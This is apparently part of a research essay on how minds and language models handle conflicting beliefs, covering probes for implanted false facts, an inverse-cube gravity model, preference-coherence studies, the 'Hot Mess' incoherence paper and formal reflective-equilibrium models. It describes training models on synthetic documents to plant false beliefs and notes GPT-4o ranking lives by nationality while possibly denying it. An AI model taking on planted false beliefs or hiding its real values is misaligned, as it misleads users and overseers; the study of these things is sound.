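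The researchers then made the test harder to pass. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested them on the one left out. These probes had a good chance of finding any single feature that separated the false claims from the true ones.

The probes detected none of the after-cutoff falsehoods and missed three of the five from before the cutoff. They did detect the subtle and egregious ones. This may mean that the model doubted those claims, but one of the probes could have been responding to the style of the documents instead. It relied partly on a feature that tracks how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

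Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a more direct method. A tool called a Jacobian lens translates the numbers inside a model into the words they make more likely. They placed a fact in Qwen3-8B's instructions and counted how many of the lens's ten highest-ranked words, just after the model had read the fact, were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". They averaged this count over the model's middle layers.

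| Model | Fact in the instructions | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | That false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | False facts implanted in other models | 0.324 |

The original model gave a clear signal when it read a falsehood. After training on documents about one false fact, a model's signal for that fact was no stronger than the original's for a true one, though it still reacted to other falsehoods. The trained model does not seem to detect the conflict for that fact at all, so the failure comes before any question of motive or ability to revise.

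The training also seems to have made the models worse at recognizing other falsehoods. The signal for other false facts was about 40% lower than in the original model. Sutradhar and Roger also asked the models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of less than 1%, while models trained on a single false fact gave it 34%. The probability they gave "real" for things that do exist stayed about the same.

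The lens detects words associated with falsehood, not disbelief itself. Sutradhar and Roger tested it on two other models that they had trained to accept whatever fact appeared in a marked part of their instructions. One model was easier to argue out of facts that gave a stronger signal (a correlation of −0.37). The other showed almost no relationship (0.03). The lens gives useful evidence about whether a model notices a conflict, but its readings don't reliably predict which beliefs the model will give up.

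### One model with two laws of gravity

The clearest case of an unresolved conflict is the model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the pull between them to a quarter under Newton's inverse-square law, but would reduce it to an eighth under an inverse-cube law.

The false law conflicts with facts that the model had almost certainly read many times. A planet moving at speed v in a circular orbit of radius r has an acceleration towards the Sun of v²/r, which gravity has to supply. If k stands for the strength of the Sun's pull, the two laws give

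- inverse square: v²/r = k/r², so the planet's year, 2πr/v, grows in proportion to r^1.5
- inverse cube: v²/r = k/r³, so the year grows in proportion to r².

Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Astronomers observe that its year lasts about 11.9 Earth years, which matches Newton's law (5.2^1.5). Under the false inverse-cube law, it would last about 27 (5.2²). That law would also make circular orbits unstable, since a planet knocked slightly inwards or outwards would keep drifting in that direction.

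The trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Yet when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. It had the knowledge to correct itself but kept using the wrong law.

Similarly, different questions drew on different fragments of David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway. A physics problem closely resembles the textbook passages in the synthetic documents and requires a formula, while a request to find mistakes requires comparing a text with the model's other information about the subject. On this account, the model contained both laws, but solving a problem did not bring them into use together, so the model had no opportunity to detect the conflict.

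The prompt helped the model notice the mistake. In the published version of this test, the researchers told models that a different language model with false beliefs had written the text, and asked what was false. A model told that a text contains a mistake will look for the strangest claim, and an inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate. In some cases models were less likely to find the falsehood when the researchers attributed the text to the model itself, which fits the evidence that models miss errors in their own work that they would catch in someone else's. Giving the model a correct text about Newton's law with the same request could show how much the hint mattered. If it rejected that law too, its criticism of the false one would be weak evidence of what it knew.

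The criticism could also change a model's answer. The test ended by asking the original question again, and on egregious facts the models repeated the falsehood much less often than before. But the correction lasted only for that conversation.

A lasting repair would need further training, perhaps on the model's own criticisms of the false law. That might lead the model to use Newton's law in both settings. But a trainer could remove the conflict just as well by training the model on its inverse-cube solutions until it stopped criticising them.

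## Whether larger language models choose and err more consistently

Researchers deliberately created the conflict between the gravity model's two laws. Ordinary language models probably contain conflicts that nobody planned. If greater capability leads a mind to remove its conflicts, larger models should have fewer. Three groups have tested this by asking models the same or related questions many times, and reached different conclusions.

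### Choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. The model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also asked it with the two outcomes swapped, so for each pair they had the percentage of times the model chose each outcome.

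They then looked for utilities that would explain the percentages. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. If x has an average utility of 1.5, y has 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x 84% of the time.

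Utilities like these fit circular preferences badly, so a good fit is evidence of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately for larger models.

They also looked for circles by taking three outcomes at random and checking whether the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%, so the fault that ruined the fruit agent is clearly rare in them. But the 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate just under 1% would still leave about 200,000 circles.

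Other results support the same conclusion. Larger models valued lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, closer to their expected utility than smaller models did. GPT-4o's preferences hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or added typing errors. However, the models followed their utilities less closely on open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. On these questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

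### Always answering "A"

Some models, especially smaller ones, often gave the same letter regardless of the order of the outcomes. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, answering "A" in both orders. But it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, whichever was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model forced to choose defaults to one letter when it is indifferent. Averaging the two orders counts such answers as a 50% chance of choosing each outcome, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices better.

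Indifference is a plausible explanation, but a gap in the model's preferences would look the same. Prices as far apart as $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 can't distinguish the two, but offering GPT-4o a choice between $3,010 and the car could, because a small bonus settles a choice only if the model is indifferent.

A consistent ranking can also contain values that most people would reject. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. A test for circular preferences can't detect this conflict, because the ranking itself is consistent and conflicts only with the model's stated principle.

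The low rate of circular preferences also does not show that any model corrected itself. Larger models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. A model that learns from its data roughly how good each outcome is will have few circular preferences from the start, without ever finding and removing one.

### Ladders of seven outcomes

A ranking can fit a model's past choices and still predict new ones poorly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by making small changes to the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

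They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven rungs. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a very deep recession at the bottom to a very mild one at the top. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the rungs in several ways, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed every check.

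They compared each rung with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times per alternative, and listed the rung first in half of the trials. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives a curve of seven points, as in these examples.

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 20, curve that passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Wins out of 20, curve that fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

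A curve passes if the win rate never falls on the way up:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

The lower curve fails because the model chose rung 5 less often than rung 4, even though rung 5 is better and both were compared with the same alternative. With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model has 3,000 curves, and its score is the share that pass.

The average score was 59.5%. The next table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

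| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger Standard model, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that companies may make small models more coherent by training them on the outputs of larger ones, but they did not test this.

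Reasoning made more difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family, where Nano with reasoning did better than Standard without it. But GLM-4.5's score fell by almost nine points with reasoning.

Each question was asked separately, so a model judging rung 5 had no record of its choice for rung 4. Even where reasoning helped, the models therefore can't have noticed conflicts between their choices. Reasoning may have helped them judge each outcome more accurately, which would remove some reversals. When the models saw two rungs together, they nearly always put them in the right order. GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning chose the better of two rungs 99.0% of the time, although only 41.3% of its curves passed.

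### A strict test for noisy choices

A curve fails if it dips at any step, however slightly. If each of the six steps up the ladder independently had an 8% chance of going the wrong way, about 61% of curves would pass (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). An average score of 59.5% is therefore compatible with models that get about 92% of the steps right.

Randomness in a model's choices makes the test even harder to pass. Suppose that a model's true probability of choosing a rung rises in equal steps from 20% at the bottom to 80% at the top, and that its 20 answers at each rung are independent. Its values are in perfect order, but by chance it will often choose some rung slightly fewer times than the one below, so it would pass only about 19% of the time.

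Ajayi and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by setting the models to temperature 0, at which a model gives its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. They report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. So chance variation between repeated answers probably explains only some of the failures.

However, repeating a question doesn't remove the effects of its wording or the order of its options. If a phrase in rung 5 makes the model less likely to choose it, it will do so in all 20 trials. If a model picks rung 4 in both orders but answers "A" in both orders for rung 5, its win rate drops from 1 to 0.5 and the curve fails. On Mazeika and colleagues' account of order effects, this model prefers rung 4 but is indifferent about the better rung 5, which is still mildly incoherent.

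The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. If the alternative is an asteroid hitting the Earth, a model may choose every rung of a ladder about personal finances all 20 times. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell the rungs apart. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest figure of any model, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one. Opus 4.6 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the ladders.

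Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend by 9 to 12 percentage points in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may have come from curves becoming flat. Counting only the passing curves that rise somewhere would help show how much of it did.

A version of GLM-4.5 without the later training that produces a chatbot scored lowest, at 10.1%. About 87% of its curves had a reliable trend, more than for most of the chatbots. But Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from the probability it gave each answer, and exact probabilities almost never tie. A dip from 0.713 to 0.712 would make a curve fail, whereas a chatbot would probably give the same letter for both rungs and pass.

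Ajayi and colleagues also report that models did worst on personal freedom and religion, and suggest that the models reproduced disagreements in their training data. This may be right, but after the checks only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion remained. One badly worded rung could therefore have lowered every religion score.

### How both results can be true

A failed curve often contains a circle. If a model prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to the alternative, and the alternative to rung 5, it has the same kind of preferences as the fruit agent. Circles can be rarer than 1 in 100 even though about 40% of curves fail, because the two figures measure different things.

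Each curve has seven rungs, which make 21 pairs. Each pair forms a set of three with the alternative, so 3,000 curves contain 63,000 such sets. Suppose every failed curve has just one pair of rungs in the wrong order.

| Curves that pass | Failed curves | Circles among sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80.1% (Opus 4.6 with reasoning) | 597 | 0.9% |
| 59.5% (average) | 1,215 | 1.9% |
| 25.3% (GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning) | 2,241 | 3.6% |

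The true rates could be higher, since a failed curve may have several pairs in the wrong order. They could also be lower, because a model that chooses rung 4 in 18 trials and rung 5 in 16 still prefers both to the alternative, so its preferences don't form a circle. Either way, a model could fail a fifth of the curves and still have circles in fewer than 1% of its sets of three.

Mazeika and colleagues also drew their outcomes at random from a very mixed list, so most of the comparisons were easy. A model is unlikely to have circular preferences among a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid. Neighbouring options on a ladder are close together by design, and a model with roughly consistent values will make its errors on close comparisons.

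The results on size may be compatible too. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion weights, many of them from 2023 and 2024, while the smallest model Ajayi and colleagues tested had 3 billion. Consistency could rise quickly among weak models and then depend more on how a company trains its models than on their size. Ajayi and colleagues' evidence about size is also fairly limited, because six of their 16 versions belong to the GPT-5.4 family.

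### The hot mess theory

Researchers can also measure how consistent a model's mistakes are. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. If so, he argued, a very capable AI would be more likely to fail by acting incoherently, as a "hot mess", than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

He supported this with a small survey. Four people listed 60 machine learning models, living things, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. In each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

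The survey measured opinions, and its question about coherence combined three judgments: whether an entity seems to pursue one fixed goal, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself. A woman who runs a business, sings in a choir and raises children has more goals than a worm does, but her goals needn't conflict.

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question at least 30 times and divided the models' errors into consistent and inconsistent parts.

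### Dividing an error in two

Let y be the correct score on a question, f the score of a single attempt, and m the average score over all attempts. The error of one attempt is

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the attempts gives

average of (f − y)² = average of (f − m)² + 2(m − y) × average of (f − m) + (m − y)².

The middle term is zero, because the attempts' differences from their own average cancel out. What remains is

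error = variance + bias².

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the correct score, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error.

Suppose a model tries ten times to write a program that passes a test, scoring 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. It passes six times, so its average score is 0.6.

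- The squared bias is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
- Six attempts are 0.4 above the average and four are 0.6 below it, so the variance is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.
- The error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, which matches the four failures in ten.

The model's error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%. If it had failed all ten times, its variance and error-incoherence would both have been zero. Hägele and colleagues scored programs this way and used related formulas for multiple-choice questions.

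### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes. In every case, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, which were also the questions they got wrong more often. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time the researchers asked it a question about being disconnected.

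To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. Long reasoning may make models inconsistent, or a model may reason for longer on the attempts where it is undecided. When the researchers instead let the models reason more, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which fits the second explanation better.

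The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that a model learns the right goal sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

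They conclude that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### What a share of the error can hide

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise when the model improves. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so the error-incoherence on one test equals the pass rate.

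| Passes out of ten | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The model that passes nine times has the smallest error and the smallest variance, but the highest error-incoherence.

The same can happen over many tests. Suppose a model always fails 40 tests out of 100, passes 20 half the time and always passes the rest. Its total error is 50 and its total variance is 5, so its error-incoherence is 10%. A larger model always passes 36 of the 40 tests that the first model fails and otherwise performs the same. Its error falls to 14 and its variance is still 5, so its error-incoherence rises to 36%, even though it is no less consistent on any test.

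Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and have higher error-incoherence. This arithmetic offers a simple explanation for the rise they found on the hardest questions. Accuracy improved fastest with size on these questions, and when a model goes from almost always failing to sometimes failing, variance makes up a larger share of its error. The arithmetic doesn't explain why error-incoherence was higher on hard questions than on easy ones. The remaining mistakes on easy questions may be fixed misconceptions, or errors in the answer key, which produce the same wrong answer every time.

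*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* makes the related argument that the experiments can't establish the paper's conclusion, because they would give the same results under a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models.

Other critics object to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the "Hot Mess" paper and its publicity switch between a narrow technical meaning of the word and the ordinary one. In a reply to that post, one of the paper's authors accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author added that the paper did not study whether a model's errors within a single attempt fit together, which is a different kind of coherence.

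The difference matters for predictions about goals. A robot that should stay where it is might drive 10 metres to the left in half of its attempts and 10 metres to the right in the other half, steering round every obstacle. Its average position is correct, so its bias is zero and its error-incoherence is 100%, yet it competently pursues a wrong goal in each attempt. A stopped clock is wrong in the same way each time someone checks it at noon, so its error-incoherence is zero, but it pursues no goal.

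Hägele and colleagues' prediction of industrial accidents also depends partly on how well people choose what to reward. They believe that the training of these models rewarded roughly the right thing for the tasks they used. But they worry that if trainers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would learn the wrong goal accurately.

### Making the answers agree

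If inconsistency comes from a lack of checking, models that check more should be more consistent. Hägele and colleagues tested this in the Qwen3 models by counting how often "Wait" appeared, as a sign of checking, relative to the length of the reasoning. On the science questions, this rate had no clear relationship with error-incoherence. On the general-knowledge questions, a higher rate went with more error-incoherence, perhaps because questions the model is unsure about increase both.

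Averaging several answers worked much better. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging 32 answers reduced it to about a thirty-second of its original value. Bias did not change. They point out that averaging is impractical for many actions in the world, such as sending an email, because they can't be undone and repeated.

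Averaging doesn't require the model to notice a conflict, and it favours whatever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. A majority vote over 99 attempts would give the wrong answer about 98% of the time. Repeated votes would almost always agree, but accuracy would fall from 40% to about 2%.

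## Computer models of reflective equilibrium

A majority vote makes answers agree without examining the reasons for them. For moral beliefs, philosophers usually recommend a more careful method. A person starts from judgements she already holds, looks for principles that would explain them, and adjusts one or the other wherever they conflict. When nothing more needs adjusting, she has reached a reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). The judgements don't have to be about particular cases, since Rawls allows for considered judgements "at all levels of generality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*).

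Critics and defenders of reflective equilibrium have long argued about where the method would lead, but nobody had described it precisely enough to find out. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned it into a procedure that a computer can run.

### Scoring a set of beliefs

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic, their negations, and a set of arguments that determine which sentences entail which others. The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a smaller set of sentences, called principles, from which she tries to derive her commitments. The theory has to be consistent given all the arguments, but the commitments only have to avoid including both a sentence and its negation, so they may contain a less obvious contradiction.

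A score measures how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

Z = w₁A + w₂S + w₃F

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are at least zero and add up to 1. Let n be the number of sentences, counting each sentence and its negation as one.

- Account: A = 1 − (d/n)². Here d is 1 for each commitment that the theory fails to entail, plus 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no view.
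- Simplicity: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences they entail, including themselves.
- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (g/n)², where g is the number of starting commitments that the agent has dropped or now denies.

The agent then repeats two steps.

1. Keep the commitments and choose the theory that gives the highest score.
2. Keep the theory and choose the commitments that give the highest score.

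When several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. She stops when neither step changes anything.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that she always stops. Neither step can lower the score, and there are only finitely many combinations, so she can't cycle through the same ones forever, as the fruit agent could.

We can learn little from the model about whether a mind would detect its own conflicts, because the agent knows every argument from the start and considers every possible theory at each step. With seven sentences, each of which she can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible positions. But Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, mentions one detailed application of the method that involves more than a hundred sentences, which would allow more than 10⁴⁷ positions. The model is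 therefore useful mainly for studying which beliefs the agent gives up after a conflict is detected, and what position she ends up with.

### A shopper's three judgements

Suppose that a shopper accepts three judgements:

- Pork: it is fine to buy pork from factory farms.
- Humans: it is wrong to make a human suffer for a small pleasure.
- Pigs: it is wrong to make a pig suffer for a small pleasure.

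She is considering two principles. "Equal treatment" holds that if it is wrong to make a human suffer for some purpose, it is wrong to make a pig suffer for it too. She already finds this convincing, so it is one of her starting commitments. "Humans only" holds that making a creature suffer for a small pleasure is wrong if the creature is human and fine otherwise.

She takes it as given that factory farms make pigs suffer and that eating pork is a small pleasure. Her judgement about pigs therefore contradicts her judgement about pork, and she has to give up one of the two judgements.

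"Humans only" entails the judgements about humans and pork, and rules out both the judgement about pigs and "equal treatment". "Equal treatment" entails nothing about pigs until she combines it with her judgement about humans, so a theory built on it needs both as principles. (In the model, any sentence can serve as a principle.) Together they entail the judgement about pigs and rule out the one about pork.

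If she adopts the equal treatment theory and brings her commitments into line with it, she gives up only her commitment about pork. Account is then 1, and simplicity and faithfulness are both 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96. If she adopts the humans-only theory, she gives up her commitments about pigs and equal treatment. Account and simplicity are then both 1, and faithfulness is 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84. The table shows the total scores under three sets of weights and the position she reaches by the two-step procedure.

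| Weights (account, simplicity, faithfulness) | Score of equal treatment | Score of humans only | She stops at | Judgement given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.960 | Equal treatment | Pork |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.974 | 0.984 | Equal treatment | Pork |
| 0.16, 0.80, 0.04 | 0.966 | 0.994 | Humans only | Pigs |

She starts with the same beliefs and arguments in every row. Whether she ends up thinking that pigs' suffering matters depends on how much she values a simple theory.

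In the second row, which uses the weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose for their own examples, she stops at the lower of the two scores. At the first step, the equal treatment theory looks better because it misses one of her four starting commitments, while the humans-only theory misses two. She adopts the equal treatment theory and adjusts her judgements to match. The humans-only theory now contradicts four of her five commitments, so it looks much worse than before. She could reach the higher score only by changing her theory and her judgements together, but the procedure changes one at a time.

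### Running the model

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model on a topic with seven sentences. The first sentence entails the third, fourth and fifth and rules out the sixth. The second entails the fifth, sixth and seventh and rules out the fourth.

In one test, the agent started by accepting the second, third, fourth and fifth sentences, although the second rules out the fourth. It then gave up the second sentence and adopted the first as its theory, which explained the other three. This is what most people would hope for from careful reflection.

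In another test she accepted the third to seventh sentences, which don't contradict one another, but she still revised them. Her first theory consisted of the second sentence, which explained three of her commitments, and the third sentence, which explained only itself. Adopting this theory meant denying the fourth sentence. She then simplified the theory by dropping the third sentence, and finally dropped that sentence from her commitments too, because nothing in the theory supported it any more.

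Beisbart and colleagues consider this a reasonable result, since her starting commitments were hard to systematise. But if all five were true, the first two sentences would both be false, because each rules out one of the five. The agent would then have given up two truths and accepted a falsehood, even though her starting commitments were consistent.

Beisbart and colleagues ran the procedure from 500 random sets of commitments on the same topic to see how often it gets stuck. In 95% of runs, it ended at a state with the highest possible score. The other 5% stopped at a state that was only locally best, as the shopper did in the second row. They call a state a full equilibrium if no other state scores higher and the commitments match the theory's consequences exactly. About 71% of all runs reached one. When they instead varied the weights at random in 500 runs of their four worked examples,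 88% reached the highest score and about 57% reached a full equilibrium.

These rates are for one small web of arguments. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants over a much wider range of settings. They could draw no general conclusion about how well any variant performs, because the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences. They also looked for better measures of simplicity. One weakness of the original formula is that it gives every theory with a single principle a perfect score of 1, even if the principle entails nothing except itself.

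### Agents who start from different judgements

The shopper's case involves one person. Defenders of the method have often hoped that people who disagree at first would agree more after reflection, while critics have replied that each person would only make her own opinions more coherent. Freivogel tested this with 13,000 randomly generated webs of arguments, each with seven sentences. For each web, he ran the model from two random sets of starting commitments.

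He counted only full equilibria, so that unfinished reflection could not explain any disagreement. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium. The two agents reached the same one in 648 of these pairs, or 27%.

Agreement can also be partial. Freivogel called two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Among pairs where both agents reached at least one full equilibrium, 7% of the starting sets were compatible, compared with 31% of the results. But 17% of the pairs with compatible starting sets led to incompatible results.

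The rise from 7% to 31% probably overstates how far the agents moved towards each other. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with every other set. The final sets never contradict themselves, because a full equilibrium contains only what a consistent theory entails. Some pairs therefore became compatible because each agent had made her own beliefs consistent. But the sets also became somewhat more alike sentence by sentence, with average similarity rising from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

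In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 webs and started the model from every possible set of commitments, 2,186 for each web. In a typical web, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. The next table shows how the results of both experiments changed with the weights. Its last column gives the median number of different full equilibria per web.

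| Weights (account, simplicity, faithfulness) | Pairs reaching the same result | Compatible before | Compatible after | Different end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

Agents agreed most when simplicity had the most weight. Freivogel's explanation is that few theories are simple and also entail a lot, so agents who insist on such theories have fewer to choose from. This explains their agreement well, but it gives no reason to think they agree on the truth, since a shared preference for an irrelevant feature, such as having an even number of words, would also leave them fewer theories to choose from.

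Freivogel concludes that the method doesn't permit just any outcome, because hundreds of starting points lead to a couple of dozen results. He is right about whole sets of beliefs, but he also found that in all 30 webs, every individual sentence was accepted in at least one full equilibrium and rejected in another. So none of the moral questions had an answer that everyone would reach regardless of their initial beliefs.

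The agents in each pair also used the same weights, knew the same arguments and agreed about which arguments were valid. Two people arguing about pork usually differ on some of this as well. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) present a separate model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They guaranteed that each member of a community would reach an equilibrium and restricted how members could deliberate, but still found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to converge on a few equilibria.

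### Prejudices that fit together

The failure to agree matters more because not every equilibrium is respectable. The oldest worry about the method is that a bigot can be in equilibrium too. Suppose someone accepts a single bigoted principle and everything that follows from it, and makes no other moral judgements. Her theory accounts for her commitments exactly, so A is 1. It has one principle, so S is 1, and she has given up nothing, so F is 1. Her total score is then 1, the maximum, whatever the weights are, so she is in full equilibrium before she has reflected at all.

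Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify anyone's beliefs. If the starting judgements are bad enough, making them coherent doesn't make them reasonable.

One reply is to keep bad judgements out at the start. Rawls wanted people to begin only from considered judgements, those made in conditions that favour good judgement. Critics think this filter is too weak and the method needs a stronger one from outside. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue for dropping even Rawls's filter, because they think the method works better if people examine distorted judgements during the process than if they exclude them beforehand.

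This is plausible for most real prejudices, which conflict with other beliefs the person holds. Someone who looks down on a group of people may also think that cruelty is wrong and that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth, and her prejudice may rest on factual claims that she could check. Beisbart and colleagues' model can take such facts into account, because its arguments can include ones that are valid only given some background theory, such as the shopper's beliefs about factory farms. But Rechnitzer and Schmidt's reply depends on the bigot holding some belief that conflicts with her prejudice, and the bigot who scores 1 has no such belief.

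Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective equilibrium and understanding* (2021), answer that case more directly. They require enough of a person's commitments to have some credibility of their own, apart from how well they fit together, so the perfectly coherent bigot would fail. The requirement is reasonable, but it resembles the concession coherence theorists make when they give a special role to beliefs close to experience. Something besides coherence has to rule out the bigot's equilibrium, and moral judgements have no agreed counterpart to observation. The 2021 model from Beisbart and colleagues doesn't include independent credibility. It treats every starting commitment alike, although they think it would be straightforward to give some more weight than others.

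The related complaint that the method is too conservative is easier to settle. Beisbart and colleagues point out that how conservative the method is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. But in the model, even an agent who gave faithfulness no weight would not revise the perfect bigot's views, because they already have the highest scores for account and simplicity.

### The order of reflection

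In Freivogel's first experiment, 13,621 of the 26,000 runs could end in a full equilibrium, and 23% of those could end in more than one, because the agent reached ties, which the model broke at random. So the model doesn't support even what Kelly and McGrath granted for the sake of argument, that one person with one set of starting judgements would always end up in the same place.

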